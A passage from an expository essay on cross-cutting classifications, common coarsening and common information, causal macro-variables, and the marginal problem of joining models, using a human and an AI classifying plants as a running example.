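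Replacing a category's name with the list preserves more than Kuhn's view suggests. True statements about the category's members stay true, and false ones stay false. For example, "All food plants nourish people" becomes "species 1 nourishes people and species 2 nourishes people". The replacement also preserves a goal such as gathering food, because that goal depends only on which plants are food.

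But replacing the kind with a list removes a reason for making predictions. Suppose someone eats species 2 and thrives. A person who thinks of food as a kind then has some reason to expect species 1 to be nourishing too. A chemist who groups 2 with 3 would sooner expect species 3, a medicine, to be nourishing. They draw different conclusions even though both know exactly which plants are on the list. Khalidi argues in his 2023 book that a real kind has to support such inferences from some of its properties to others, and that a disjunction, a set of alternatives joined by "or", isn't enough.

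Combining two useful classifications produces smaller cells, but these don't necessarily support better predictions and may support no laws of their own. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of things that are both round and green, such as Granny Smith apples, unripe oranges and some tennis balls. Whatever is true of all green things or all round things is true of them, but they have nothing else in common.

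A list also doesn't tell people how to classify new cases. Uranus, discovered in 1781, isn't on the old list of seven planets, but a geocentric astronomer would have had reason to count it as one because it wanders against the fixed stars. We can state that rule in modern words, so the old category is intelligible to us. But to apply it to new cases, we need to know the reason for the grouping as well as its members.

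Translating a word by listing what it applies to fails completely for kinds that have no members. McDonough mentions phlogiston, which chemists once believed was released when things burn, and the aether, which physicists once believed filled space. Probably neither exists, so both lists would be empty and the two words would mean the same thing. McDonough concludes that the concept determines the members, not the other way round.

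A translator can fill these gaps with an explanation, such as "people who used this word expected these things to behave alike, for the following reasons". A reader can then follow the old arguments and predict what their authors would have said about a new case. This is close to what Kuhn meant by learning a language. He was right that translators can't always substitute one word for another, but this is a much smaller obstacle than "incommensurable" suggests.

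### Rivals and neighbours

Khalidi agrees with Kuhn that cross-cutting classifications can't be translated into one another, but he doesn't think this makes them rivals. Genetics can't be translated into cosmology either, and those sciences aren't rivals. Parasitology and zoology both deal with fleas, but zoologists who use the Linnaean system mainly want to know how organisms are related by descent, while parasitologists want to know how organisms live together now. Classical and relativistic mechanics, by contrast, are rivals because physicists had roughly the same interests in developing both.

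Interests also help explain when a scientific category replaces an everyday one. Khalidi draws on the anthropologist Scott Atran, who found that many folk classifications of plants and animals survive beside the scientific ones. Folk categories of disease are an exception, and Khalidi explains this by saying that doctors and patients both want the patient to get better.

Khalidi argues that interests only guide the choice of categories, which still have to pass the usual tests of prediction and explanation, so people can't rescue a failed theory just by claiming that it serves a different interest. He admits that it isn't entirely clear how interests produce cross-cutting classifications, and it is often hard to say what a scientist's interests are.

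Looking for contradictory predictions is easier. Calling a flea an insect leads us to expect six legs, and calling it a parasite leads us to expect that it feeds on a host. A flea can meet both expectations, but "gold" and "silver" give contradictory expectations about the same ring. Copernicus's followers contradicted geocentric astronomers about whether the Earth moves, and would have done so however anyone used the word "planet". A sailor can use an almanac that lists the Sun with the planets without taking a side on whether the Earth moves. The no-overlap principle is therefore reasonable for kinds that give competing predictions about the same features, but there is no reason to apply it to all scientific kinds.

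McDonough revises the principle in another way, by dropping the rule that kinds within one theory can't overlap, which he thinks lacks both evidence and scientific motivation. He keeps the rule that the kinds of two rival theories are incompatible if they overlap. In his view, a scientific kind is one that helps guide a group's research, and people can understand a group's kinds without endorsing them, as historians do with phlogiston. Scientists who fully endorse a theory also believe that its kinds offer the best current description of their subject.

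The revised rule still depends on a separate account of rivalry. Zoologists and parasitologists use kinds that overlap, so a rule about overlap alone would count their theories as incompatible even though they do different research.

McDonough's illustration of the rule is also wrong. He compares a classification of letters into {A}, {B} and {C, D} with one into {A, B}, {C} and {D}, and says that adding the kinds of one to the other would break the hierarchy. But {A, B} contains {A} and {B}, and {C, D} contains {C} and {D}, so all six kinds fit into a single tree. The two classifications cross-cut only in the harmless patchwork way, like the two lists of mouse lemurs and night monkeys. The plants would be a better illustration, because "food" and the AI's {2, 3} overlap and neither contains the other.

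### Categories that suit other agents

Two agents that arrive at the same categories independently have much less need for translation. Franklin-Hall (2015), in *Natural kinds as categorical bottlenecks*, makes this sort of agreement the test of a natural kind. She offers it as an alternative to the simpler idea that natural kinds are whatever categories best serve our aims, which has absurd results. If our only aim were to pick out a group consisting of three ceiling fans and a particular geranium, that group would be a natural kind.

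Franklin-Hall instead counts a category as natural if it serves both actual scientists and most "neighbouring agents", inquirers whose aims and mental abilities differ somewhat from ours. The category need not be the best possible one for each of them. The name "bottleneck" refers to how liquid from all parts of a bottle flows through the same neck.

There are two reasons to expect bottlenecks in our world. First, properties come in clusters. An inquirer interested only in melting points and another interested only in flame colours would both have reason to separate copper from tin. Second, the same things play a role in many processes. Neurons help to explain the behaviour of both snails and seals, so agents who want to explain very different behaviours would all find the category useful.

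Properties don't always cluster, and Franklin-Hall gives examples where an inquirer's interests would affect which categories they use. Tooth wear can depend on where an animal lives, so some animals' teeth may resemble those of neighbours of another species more than those of their own. An inquirer who cared only about tooth wear would need categories that cut across species. Scientists who cared only about how materials behave in a centrifuge might sort them by density, which would cut across the chemical elements. The philosopher Robin Hendry has suggested that if early chemists had cared more about the speed of reactions, they might have defined elements by atomic weight as well as atomic number. That classification would have refined ours without cutting across it.

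In his 2023 book, Khalidi objects that kinds don't depend on us just because our interests influence how we classify things. He thinks the world contains many real kinds and that our interests lead us to notice some of them before others. The two views differ on what makes a kind natural, but on either one, agents with different interests can end up with cross-cutting categories that all support good predictions.

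Franklin-Hall uses examples rather than measurements to support the claim that other agents would converge on our categories. The claim also covers only agents fairly similar to us, as judged by us. An AI system's abilities or aims might be far too different from ours for the claim to apply.

Even an agent inside the neighbourhood might not have the categories people care about most. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* uses "culinary vegetables" as an example of a classification that is neither arbitrary nor natural, because it reflects human interests. "Food", "medicine" and "ornament" are similar. Physicists on another planet might well sort atoms by atomic number, but they would have no particular reason to group rhubarb with apples.

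## What do two cross-cutting models still share?

Two agents can use different categories and still agree on some coarser ones. A cook and a botanist disagree about whether a tomato is a fruit, but both would call it a plant. Each agent can work out the shared category from its own category alone, and the two always get the same answer. The finest model that both agents' models refine is called their common coarsening, and it contains everything they agree on in this strict sense.

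### Linking cells that overlap

To find the common coarsening, we first link a cell of one model to a cell of the other whenever the two share a state. We then group all the cells that are connected, directly or through other cells. Each group is one cell of the common coarsening.

In the six-plant example, the AI's cells and the human's form a single chain in which each cell overlaps the next: {1}, food, {2, 3}, medicine, {4, 5}, ornament, {6}. The common coarsening therefore has one cell containing all six plants. The only information the two models share is that the thing is one of the six plants.

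No other method could find more shared categories, because any shared category that contains species 2 must contain species 1 through 6. It must contain species 1, because people don't separate 1 from 2, and species 3, because the AI doesn't separate 2 from 3. It must then contain 4, because people don't separate 3 from 4, and by the same reasoning it must contain 5 and 6.

Splitting one of the AI's cells is enough to change the result:

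| The AI's cells | Common coarsening | Human category that survives |
|---|---|---|
| {1}, {2, 3}, {4, 5}, {6} | all six species together | none |
| {1}, {2, 3}, {4}, {5}, {6} | {1, 2, 3, 4} and {5, 6} | ornament |
| {1}, {2}, {3}, {4, 5}, {6} | {1, 2} and {3, 4, 5, 6} | food |

In the second row, the chain breaks between medicine and ornament, so both agents can tell ornaments from everything else but still can't agree on which plants are food. Medicine is in the middle of the chain, so the two models share it only if the AI splits both mixed cells, in which case its model refines the human one. In general, the models share a human category if no cell of the AI's model crosses the category's border.

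The method also works for more than two models. Karakasis and Saad (2026), in *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond*, describe a result by Tyagi and colleagues that lets us combine the first two models, then combine the result with the third, and so on. Each new model can only merge cells or leave them unchanged. The categories an AI shares with all of a thousand people can therefore be no finer than those it shares with any one of them.

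### Common knowledge

Game theorists use the same construction to describe common knowledge. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) says that two people have common knowledge of an event if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that, and so on without end.

Suppose a cook learns only whether a plant is food, medicine or ornament, a chemist learns only its chemical group, and each understands the other's scheme. The plant is species 1. Both of them know that it isn't an ornament, but this is not common knowledge, as we can see by following the steps:

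1. The chemist's group is {1}, so the chemist knows that the plant isn't an ornament.
2. The cook knows that the plant is species 1 or 2. The chemist's group must then be {1} or {2, 3}, and neither contains an ornament, so the cook knows that the chemist knows.
3. The chemist knows that the cook has "food", and can repeat the cook's reasoning. So the chemist knows that the cook knows that the chemist knows.
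4. The cook can't be sure of step 3. If the plant were species 2, the chemist would have to allow for species 3. In that case the cook would have "medicine" and would have to allow for species 4, whose chemical group contains an ornament.

Each step in this reasoning follows one link of the chain, which eventually reaches an ornament. An event is common knowledge only if it includes the whole cell of the common coarsening that contains the true state. *Probability Space & Aumann Agreement*, an online post about the theorem, finds that cell the same way, by repeatedly merging overlapping cells.

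Aumann proved that if two people start with the same probabilities, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, then their current probabilities are equal. Common knowledge requires the cook's probability to be the same in each of the cook's cells inside the shared cell, so it equals the event's probability given the shared cell. The chemist's probability equals this too, for the same reason.

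If the plant is species 2, the cook is certain that it is food, while the chemist gives this a probability of one half. The theorem allows this difference because neither probability is common knowledge. Once they tell each other their probabilities, both can combine their information to work out that the plant is species 2, but each then has a finer classification than before.

### Common information

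Gács and Körner had reached the same construction in 1973 from a problem in communication. They asked how much two variables have in common if two people, each seeing a different one, must both be able to compute the common part without error.

Karakasis and Saad give the example of two camera systems from different manufacturers that use different labels for the traffic at a road junction. The operator wants a lookup table for each system that converts its labels into one shared set. Calling everything an "object" would always work but would be useless. The finest labels on which the tables always agree are "light vehicle", "heavy vehicle" and "person". One system's "car" and the other's "sedan" and "SUV" all become "light vehicle".

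Gács and Körner measure the common part by its entropy, the average uncertainty about a variable, which is one bit for a fair coin. In the second row of the plant table, the shared distinction between ornaments and the rest has an entropy of about 0.92 bits, compared with about 1.58 bits for the three human categories. In the first row, the common part has zero entropy.

Two variables can be related even when their common information is zero. Suppose that two lamps each have their own switch, and that a lamp lights only when its own switch and a shared master switch are both on. Each of the three switches is independently on half the time. If one lamp is lit, the master switch must be on, so the chance that the other lamp is lit rises from one quarter to one half. But two people who each watch one lamp can't agree on any fact about the switches every time, because a dark lamp doesn't reveal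 whether the master switch is off. If each lamp also had a light showing the position of the master switch, the two people would share one bit. Karakasis and Saad use the same arithmetic with abstract bits.

### One disagreement in a thousand

The common coarsening depends only on which overlaps are possible, not on how often they happen, so a rare disagreement can leave the two models with no shared distinctions.

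Two yes/no variables, each equally likely to be "yes" or "no", might disagree once in 1,000 cases. They then share about 0.989 bits of mutual information, the average amount that learning one tells us about the other, out of a possible 1 bit. But all four combinations of answers sometimes occur, which links every cell of both variables, so their common coarsening has a single cell. If the variables never disagreed, their common information would be 1 bit, but even a tiny probability of disagreement reduces it to zero.

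The same is true of many ordinary measurements. Karakasis and Saad note that if two quantities jointly follow a bell-curve distribution and are not perfectly correlated, they have no common information, however strong the correlation is. This could easily be true of the readings from two good thermometers in the same room.

Gács and Körner also proved that collecting more data doesn't help. Suppose two people each record one side of a long run of the yes/no pairs, and each tries to produce the same string of bits from their own record, with a small rate of error allowed. *A short proof of the Gács-Körner theorem* (Csirmaz, 2023) shows that the number of shared bits per pair is still zero in the limit, unless the table of joint probabilities splits into separate blocks. In our example, two records of a million answers differ in about a thousand places, and neither person knows which. If each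 person reports only the majority answer in a very long record, the reports disagree about 2 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.1 per cent for a single pair.

Whether this strictness is a fault depends on the use. A manufacturer who wants two cameras to count cars probably doesn't mind one disagreement in a thousand. Someone who relies on two labels to keep poisonous plants out of a kitchen might mind a lot. The common coarsening suits the kitchen because it guarantees agreement, but it may be too coarse to distinguish anything.

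### Allowing some error

Researchers have loosened the definition in several ways, and each gives up part of the guarantee.

The most direct way is to ignore weak links. Salamatian, Cohen and Médard (2016), in *Maximum Entropy Functions*, look for the most informative shared label such that one person's version leaves at most a chosen amount of uncertainty, the tolerance, about the other's. At a tolerance of zero, this is the original definition. For the two yes/no variables, the uncertainty is about 0.011 bits, so any tolerance above that restores the whole bit. In the plant example, if we accept a disagreement about one species in six, "food" and "not food" become shared labels. The AI could count only {1} as food and be wrong about species 2.

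Salamatian and colleagues developed this to compress data from two sources, and they correct the disagreements with a helper that sees when the two labels differ. People who used approximate labels to give an AI instructions would need something similar, such as a person who could inspect the doubtful plants. The tolerance measures only how uncertain the labels are, so a rare disagreement with terrible consequences gets no extra weight. The best pair of labels is also hard to find in general, and they offer an approximate algorithm.

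Kleinman and colleagues, whose work Karakasis and Saad describe, let the shared variable be random. Both observations must lead to the same probabilities for its value, but neither has to determine the value. For a finite number of categories, this finds nothing beyond the original definition if we enforce the requirement strictly, because linked cells must give the same probabilities, and therefore so must all cells in a connected group. Csirmaz uses nearly the same argument in his proof. The method can find more only because, in practice, it trains a neural network with a penalty that discourages differences in these probabilities but doesn't forbid them.

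Wyner's 1975 definition instead uses the hidden factor that explains all of the dependence between two variables while carrying as little information about them as possible. For two microphones recording one speaker, that factor is the voice. Once we know what the speaker said, one recording gives no further information about the other. For the two yes/no variables, the factor is a hidden bit that each variable copies with an error about once in 2,000 cases. Wyner's measure is the information this bit carries about the two variables, which is about 0.999 bits. According to *An Elementary Completeness Proof for Secure Two-Party Computation Primitives* (2014), the measure changes continuously as the probabilities change, so one rare disagreement can't reduce it to zero.

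However, nobody can observe the factor, and even someone with both records couldn't work out the hidden bit for certain. The bit may be a good explanation of why two models agree so often, but an instruction that mentions it gives neither person anything definite to check.

### Two bundles and three variables

Causal models can have a common coarsening of their bundles as well as of their states. For example, in the causal chain X1 → X2 → X3, X1 is the soil in a field, X2 is the amount of toxin in a plant grown there, and X3 is whether the person who eats the plant falls ill.

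A grower's model combines the soil and the toxin into one variable, the crop, and has one arrow, from crop to illness. A doctor's model combines the toxin and the illness into one variable, the poisoning, and has one arrow, from soil to poisoning.

We can apply the same linking method to these two cross-cutting bundlings. The bundles {X1, X2} and {X2, X3} both contain the toxin, so they join, and the common coarsening is a single bundle of all three variables. It keeps neither arrow, because there is no second variable to point to. The only intervention left is to set the soil, the toxin and the illness all at once, which leaves nothing to predict.

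The grower can say what would happen to the eater if someone replaced the crop with a toxin-free one. The doctor can say whether better soil would prevent poisonings. Both answers are correct, but neither question makes sense in the shared model.

An arrow survives if both models have a boundary in the same place. Suppose we add a fourth variable, X4, for the length of the patient's hospital stay. If one model bundles only the soil with the toxin and the other bundles only the illness with the hospital stay, their common coarsening is {X1, X2} and {X3, X4}, and the arrow between toxin and illness remains.

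The grower and the doctor can still agree about states if each records every value inside their bundles. Both can then describe the outcome "the eater stays well", but their shared causal model doesn't include a way to bring it about. The common coarsening of states can therefore include a goal even when the common coarsening of bundles includes no plan for achieving it.

### Can causal macro-variables cross-cut?

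In the chain, we chose the variables. Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2015), in *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems*, show how to construct them from very detailed measurements called micro-variables, such as every pixel of an image or every spike from a set of neurons. They group two images if each possible neural recording would be as likely after showing one as after showing the other. These groups form the coarsest partition of the images that loses nothing about their effects, and each group becomes a value of a macro-variable.

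One test of the method used a simulated experiment with 100 neurons. An image with a horizontal bar makes half the neurons fire in a joint pulse with probability 0.8, and one with a vertical bar makes the same neurons fire in a 30-hertz rhythm with probability 0.8. The other neurons don't respond to the images but fire rhythmically half the time. From 10,000 images, the algorithm recovered the correct four groups of images, those with a horizontal bar, a vertical bar, both or neither. It didn't split the recordings by the other neurons' irrelevant rhythm.

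An agent that only watches groups states by what they predict, while an agent that can experiment groups them by what they cause. Chalupka and colleagues prove that the experimenter's partition almost always coarsens the watcher's. Suppose that two medicines have the same effect, but sicker people tend to choose one of them. The watcher separates the medicines because their recorded outcomes differ, while the experimenter merges them. For the two partitions to cross-cut, some medicines with different effects would need identical recorded outcomes, which would happen only if differences in who chose each medicine exactly cancelled the difference in effect.

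Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt had proved a version for a single chosen effect in *Visual Causal Feature Learning* (2014). *Causal Feature Learning in the Social Sciences* (2025) extends the theorem to continuous variables by sorting their values into bins. "Almost always" means that the exceptions have zero volume in the space of all possible probabilities. *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents* (Kinney and Watson, 2020) points out that this matters only if we accept volume as a measure of how likely the exceptions are. With limited data, medicines that nearly match could also end up in the same group.

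The theorem, even if we accept it, compares only partitions made for the same effects. Macro-variables made for different effects can cross-cut, and Chalupka and colleagues' simulation contains an example. If we care only about the pulse, we should group the images by whether they have a horizontal bar, and if we care only about the rhythm, by whether they have a vertical bar. The first grouping merges an image that has only a horizontal bar with one that has both bars, and the second separates them. The reverse is true of an image with only a vertical bar and one with both. All four combinations of bars occur, so the common coarsening of the two groupings is a single cell.

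Both groupings are sound causal models of the same system, and both coarsen the same four-way partition. Chalupka and colleagues call such partial causes "subsidiary" and say that almost all possible systems have none. They take independent subsidiary causes as a strong sign that the system contains separate physical mechanisms. Much of science deals with mechanisms that we can study separately, so this kind of cross-cutting is probably much more common in practice than among random systems.

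All of this assumes that the micro-variables are fine enough to distinguish states that have different effects. Chalupka and colleagues leave open what happens if the measurements merge such states.

### Which goals survive

A goal can be stated in the common coarsening if it gives the same value to all the states in each shared cell. These are the same goals that can be stated without error in both original models, because a goal that depends only on the human's category and also only on the AI's category can't change value along a chain of overlapping cells.

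With the original six plants, the only goals that survive treat all the species alike, such as "gather as many plants as possible". If the AI splits {4, 5}, then "gather ornaments" and "avoid ornaments" survive, but "gather food" and "gather medicine" do not. A goal that values food and medicine equally would also survive, although the two models still divide those plants differently.

Kinney and Watson give a more troubling case, though they use it to criticize Chalupka and colleagues' method. In their invented figures, a Marlboro smoker has a 2.6 per cent chance of dying before 50 and the same chance of living past 90. For smokers of other brands, both chances are 2.4 per cent, and for non-smokers both are 0.1 per cent. Because the two outcomes are equally likely within each group, the method merges them into one value. It also separates Marlboro smokers from other smokers because their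 chances differ slightly.

Kinney and Watson propose grouping by an agent's preferences instead. The agent in their example strongly prefers a long life and does best by not smoking. Grouping by its preferences separates early deaths from late ones and merges all smokers, because neither kind of smoking is the best choice.

The two models cross-cut when both are treated as models of a person's smoking and age at death together. The causal model has nine cells and the preference-based model has eight. Their common coarsening has six, formed by combining smoker or non-smoker with three groups of ages at death: 50 to 69, 70 to 89, and a single group for deaths before 50 or after 90.

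The goal of preventing early deaths can't be stated in these shared terms. The nearest substitute would be to make the mixed group smaller. An agent that pursued this substitute would have as much reason to prevent people from living past 90 as from dying before 50.

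## Can two cross-cutting models be joined into a finer one?

Two models can be combined into their common refinement, which keeps every distinction that either model makes, whereas their common coarsening keeps only the distinctions that both make. To build the refinement, we intersect each cell of one model with each cell of the other and discard the empty intersections.

For the six plants, the intersections contain these species:

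| | {1} | {2, 3} | {4, 5} | {6} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 1 | 2 | none | none |
| Medicine | none | 3 | 4 | none |
| Ornament | none | none | 5 | 6 |

Six of the twelve combinations contain a plant, and each of those six contains only one, so the common refinement is the list of species. "Gather food" now means gathering from two specific cells. Both models' predictions still apply, so we can expect a medicine from {2, 3} to bring down a fever and its extract to turn that group's colour.

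The common refinement doesn't always separate every species. For example, a seventh species that was a food and was in the same chemical group as species 2 and 3 would share a cell with species 2.

We could fill in this table easily because we knew which species each category contained. Often nobody has compared the two classifications on the same things. People may know how common food plants are, and the AI's developers may know how common each chemical group is, but nobody may know how many foods are in each group. Whether models of overlapping sets of variables can all be parts of one joint model is called the marginal problem, after the totals written in the margins of a table.

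### What the totals leave open

Suppose we know only that each human category contains two plants and that the AI's four groups contain one, two, two and one. There are 33 ways to fill in the table with those totals. In 6 of them, each of the AI's groups lies inside a single human category, so the AI's model refines the human one. In the other 27, the models cross-cut. The totals alone therefore don't determine whether the AI's model refines the human one.

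Two models always have at least one joint model if they agree about the variables they share. Atserias and Kolaitis (2020), in *Consistency, Acyclicity, and Positive Semirings*, give a recipe for it. Suppose one model covers soil and toxin, the other covers toxin and illness, and both give the same probabilities for toxin. We draw a soil type and a toxin level from the first model, then draw an outcome from the second model's cases with that toxin level:

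P(soil, toxin, illness) = P(soil, toxin) × P(toxin, illness) / P(toxin)

Physicists who study a related problem describe this as "gluing" two distributions together along their overlap, according to *Kochen-Specker Contextuality* (2021).

Other joint models usually exist. One of Atserias and Kolaitis's examples amounts to two fair coins and a third variable that never changes. The separate models are consistent with the coins matching half the time, nearly always, or anywhere in between. The recipe gives the joint model with the greatest entropy, which adds no connection between soil and illness beyond the one toxin accounts for.

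This is a sensible default, but it can be badly wrong. The two plant classifications share no variables, so the recipe treats them as independent and assigns a third of every chemical group to food. It gives a total probability of 4/9 to combinations that no plant has, such as ornaments in {1}. It would also make any two classifications look cross-cutting, even if one refined the other.

### Three pairs with no joint model

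Three models may be impossible to join even if they agree on every variable they share. Suppose three botanists study whether plants are bitter, hairy or poisonous, and each records only two of the traits. The first finds that every plant is either bitter or hairy but never both. The second finds the same for hairy and poisonous, and the third for poisonous and bitter. Each trait occurs in half the plants, so any two botanists agree about the trait they both recorded.

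No plant can fit all three findings. If it is bitter, it isn't hairy, so it must be poisonous, and therefore it isn't bitter. Assuming it isn't bitter leads to the same kind of contradiction.

Among three yes/no traits, at most two of the three pairs can differ, because two of the traits must have the same value. In any joint model, the probabilities that each pair differs therefore add up to at most 2. In the botanists' findings, they add up to 3. Even if each pair differed only three-quarters of the time, the sum would be 2.25, and a joint model would still be impossible.

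Atserias and Kolaitis compare such cases with M. C. Escher's lithograph of a staircase that seems to climb forever, where every part looks right but nobody could build the whole. Anyone can check all three traits on one real plant, so with real plants we would conclude that the botanists had sampled different populations or that one of them had made a mistake.

### When pairwise agreement is enough

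The mathematician Vorob'ev (1962), in *Consistent Families of Measures and Their Extensions*, found exactly which patterns of overlap are safe. His question came from game theory. *On monogamy of non-locality and macroscopic averages* (2014) uses a simpler version of his condition, which we can check by hand:

1. List the set of variables that each model covers, and drop any set that lies inside another.
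2. Delete every variable that appears in only one of the remaining sets.
3. Repeat both steps until no variables are left or nothing more changes.

If all the variables disappear, any models with this pattern of overlap have a joint model as long as they agree wherever they overlap. If some variables remain, some models with this pattern agree on every overlap but have no joint model.

For example, suppose three studies cover soil and toxin, toxin and illness, and illness and length of hospital stay. Soil and hospital stay each appear in only one study, so we delete them. The first study then covers only toxin and the third only illness. The second covers both, so we drop the other two. Toxin and illness now appear in only one study, so we delete them too. The botanists' three studies form a ring in which every trait appears in two studies, so we can't delete anything.

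A ring doesn't guarantee a conflict. If the botanists had found that the three traits were unrelated, their results would fit together easily.

Database researchers found an equivalent condition in 1983 while asking when separate tables could all come from one large table. Atserias and Kolaitis point out that the researchers apparently didn't know of Vorob'ev's work.

One person's model and one AI's model always pass this test, because a ring needs at least three sets. If the two models agree on what they share, the remaining problem is that too many joint models fit. A ring can arise when people compare several systems two at a time. Suppose one team compares human labels with a first AI's labels, a second team compares the first AI's labels with a second AI's, and a third team compares the second AI's labels with human labels. If the teams use different samples, their three tables might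 have no joint model, even if each table is accurate for its own sample.

### Measurements that nobody can make together

In quantum physics, separate results can lack a joint model even when nobody has made a mistake. The mathematician Ernst Specker illustrated this in 1960 with a parable, reprinted and analysed in *Specker's Parable of the Over-protective Seer* (Liang, Spekkens and Wiseman, 2010). A seer who doesn't want his daughter to marry asks each suitor to predict which of three boxes contain a gem. The suitor must then open two boxes that he predicted were both full or both empty. One always turns out to be full and the other empty, so no suitor ever succeeds, although random guessing should work a quarter of the time.

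Eventually the daughter opens two boxes that her favourite suitor had marked differently, and his prediction is right. She tries to open the third box and can't.

The boxes behave like the botanists' three traits. A hidden mechanism that moved the gems could produce this behavior, but Liang and colleagues ask whether nature could produce it without a trick. It can't with the ideal measurements of quantum theory. If physicists can make each pair of three such measurements together, they can make all three together, and the combined results are a joint model. *The problem of quantum correlations and the totalitarian principle* (2019) uses a different proof to rule out Specker's boxes for ideal measurements.

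Longer rings do occur. Suppose Alice and Bob each receive one of a pair of particles. Alice can make measurement A1 or A2 on hers, but not both, and Bob can make B1 or B2 on his, but not both. Every measurement has a yes/no result. The pairs of measurements they can make together form a ring: A1 with B1, B1 with A2, A2 with B2, and B2 with A1.

At most three of these four statements can be true at once: A1 and B1 match, B1 and A2 match, A2 and B2 match, and B2 and A1 differ. If the first three hold, all four results are the same, so B2 and A1 cannot differ. In any joint model, the probabilities of the four statements therefore add up to at most 3. This is a form of Bell's inequality, named after the physicist John Bell.

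For suitably prepared particles, quantum theory predicts a probability of about 0.85 for each statement, and a sum of about 3.41. Experiments have repeatedly found sums above 3. The separate results still agree where they overlap, because the frequency of "yes" for B1 is the same whichever measurement Alice makes. Atserias and Kolaitis therefore treat Bell's theorem as a case of the marginal problem with no solution.

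We can draw each measurement as a point and join two points by a line if physicists can make both measurements together. *Necessary and sufficient condition for contextuality from incompatibility* (2018) proves that a joint model always exists if every ring of four or more points has a line between two points that aren't neighbours on the ring. A triangle doesn't prevent a joint model in this version, because physicists can make all three of its measurements at once and their data include the combined results.

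Classifying plants doesn't raise this problem, because a chemist can analyse a plant after a cook has labelled it. A person and an AI system can usually label the same thing too. If neither label changes the other, the labels have a joint model, even if nobody has recorded it.

### Joining two causal models

Two probability distributions that agree on their shared variables always have a joint distribution, but two causal models may not have a joint causal model. This is because causal models can also specify what would have happened to the same individual in other circumstances.

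Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2022) study the simplest case in *Causal Inference Through the Structural Causal Marginal Problem*. One study records a treatment, X, and whether each patient recovers, Z. Another records a medical condition, Y, and recovery. No study records all three variables. The treatment and the condition are independent, and neither shares a hidden cause with recovery.

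In a model of treatment and recovery, there are four types of patient: those who never recover, always recover, recover only if treated, or recover only if untreated. A trial can't show which type a patient is, since nobody can both treat and not treat the same patient. It gives only the recovery rates with and without treatment, which leave one number undetermined, such as the share of patients who would never recover.

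Suppose half the patients recover whether or not doctors treat them. Two extreme models fit this result:

- In the luck model, half the patients always recover and half never do. The treatment affects nobody.
- In the reversal model, half recover only if treated and half only if untreated. The treatment changes everybody's outcome.

Both models predict that 50 per cent of patients will recover under any treatment policy that ignores their types, so no trial of the treatment alone can distinguish between the models. But they differ on whether the treatment caused a given patient's recovery.

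Treatment and condition are each yes/no, so there are four combinations of them. A patient either recovers or doesn't under each combination, which gives 2⁴ = 16 types of patient. If we fix the condition, each of the 16 types reduces to one of four simpler types, so a mixture of the 16 types determines the mixture in each of the two smaller models. The smaller models can merge only if some mixture of the 16 types produces both, which a computer can check by solving a set of linear equations and inequalities.

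In one of Gresele and colleagues' examples, put in medical terms, the condition is having a certain enzyme. Sixty per cent of patients have the enzyme, nobody without it recovers, and half of all patients recover. The reversal model can't be joined with these findings because it implies that every patient would recover either with the treatment or without it, but the 40 per cent who lack the enzyme recover in neither case.

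The trial alone is consistent with anywhere from 0 to 50 per cent of patients never recovering. The enzyme study raises the minimum to 40 per cent. At that minimum, the treatment helps 10 per cent of patients and harms 10 per cent. If only half the patients had the enzyme, it would determine every outcome, and the luck model would be the only one consistent with the data.

The enzyme study refuted the reversal model outright because only one model of enzyme and recovery fits its data. When the data leave a number undetermined in each model, a particular pair can conflict even though each model could be joined with a different partner. We can then rule out the pair, but neither model on its own.

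Gresele and colleagues simulated 1,000 random cases under each of two sets of assumptions. Requiring the models to merge narrowed the range of possible models at least 30 per cent of the time, and in some cases removed more than half of them. They also proved that if any pair can merge, the pair with the weakest effects on individuals can. A model in which the treatment changes many people's outcomes is therefore easier to refute, and it gains some support if it keeps merging successfully with new studies.

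These conflicts concern what would have happened to individuals, but separate studies also leave gaps about interventions. Suppose half the patients have a condition and doctors treat half the patients at random. One study compares patients with and without the condition, the other compares treated and untreated patients, and both find a 50 per cent recovery rate in every group. Recovery might be random, or it might happen exactly when a patient has the condition or the treatment but not both. In the second case, doctors could cure everyone by treating only the patients without the condition, but neither study would show this.

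To use the method, we must know which variables affect which others. The computation also grows quickly, because three yes/no causes give 256 types of patient and four give 65,536. Hidden common causes add more unknowns.

### Models with different levels of detail

Both medical studies measured recovery the same way. In *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings*, Schooltink and Zennaro (2026) consider models that describe their shared variables at different levels of detail.

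In the main example, we want a model of hunters, predators, deer and squirrels in a forest. One team has a model of hunters, deer, squirrels and berry bushes. Another has a model of wolves, eagles, red deer, fallow deer and squirrels. We can translate the second model by adding wolves and eagles to get predators, and red deer and fallow deer to get deer. Both models then have variables for deer and squirrels, so this is again an ordinary marginal problem.

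They call each translation a causal embedding. In an ordinary causal abstraction, the detailed model covers the whole coarse model, but an embedded model may cover only part of it. Within that part, one variable affects another only if, in the detailed model, a variable matching the first affects a variable matching the second. An embedding is consistent if intervening and then translating gives the same result as translating and then intervening, which is the usual test for a causal abstraction.

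Schooltink and Zennaro's theorem states that if several models all embed consistently into one coarse model, and every variable in them has a counterpart there, then the coarse model solves the joint problem. The proof is mostly a check against the definition of a solution. The theorem helps us recognize a joint model but not find one, and they leave algorithms for learning embeddings to future work. The forest example doesn't quite meet the theorem's conditions, since the berry bushes have no counterpart. We would first have to treat them as an unobserved influence on the animals.

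Consistency is also harder to achieve than the example suggests. In the simulated system, each extra eagle directly reduces the number of squirrels by five, while wolves have no direct effect on squirrels, so the total number of predators doesn't determine what happens to the squirrels. The paper does allow for embeddings with some error.

Even consistent embeddings don't determine a single joint model. Schooltink and Zennaro show this with three yes/no variables, where one model covers X and Y and another covers Y and Z. Suppose X is whether a field has clay soil, Y is whether a plant grown there contains a toxin, and Z is whether the person who eats the plant falls ill. As in their example, 60 per cent of fields have clay, and the toxin appears in 60 per cent of plants on clay and 30 per cent of plants elsewhere, so three-quarters of the toxic plants grow on clay.

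Suppose that 60 per cent of the people who eat a toxic plant fall ill. The soil might make no difference, or 80 per cent might fall ill after eating toxic plants from clay and nobody after eating those from other soil, perhaps because clay supplies a second poison. Both possibilities fit the two models exactly, but toxic plants from sandy fields are dangerous only in the first. Schooltink and Zennaro conjecture that the joint model is unique if at least one embedding constrains every arrow and every hidden common cause. This example doesn't meet that condition, because neither model covers a direct arrow from soil to illness.

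### What merging the data adds

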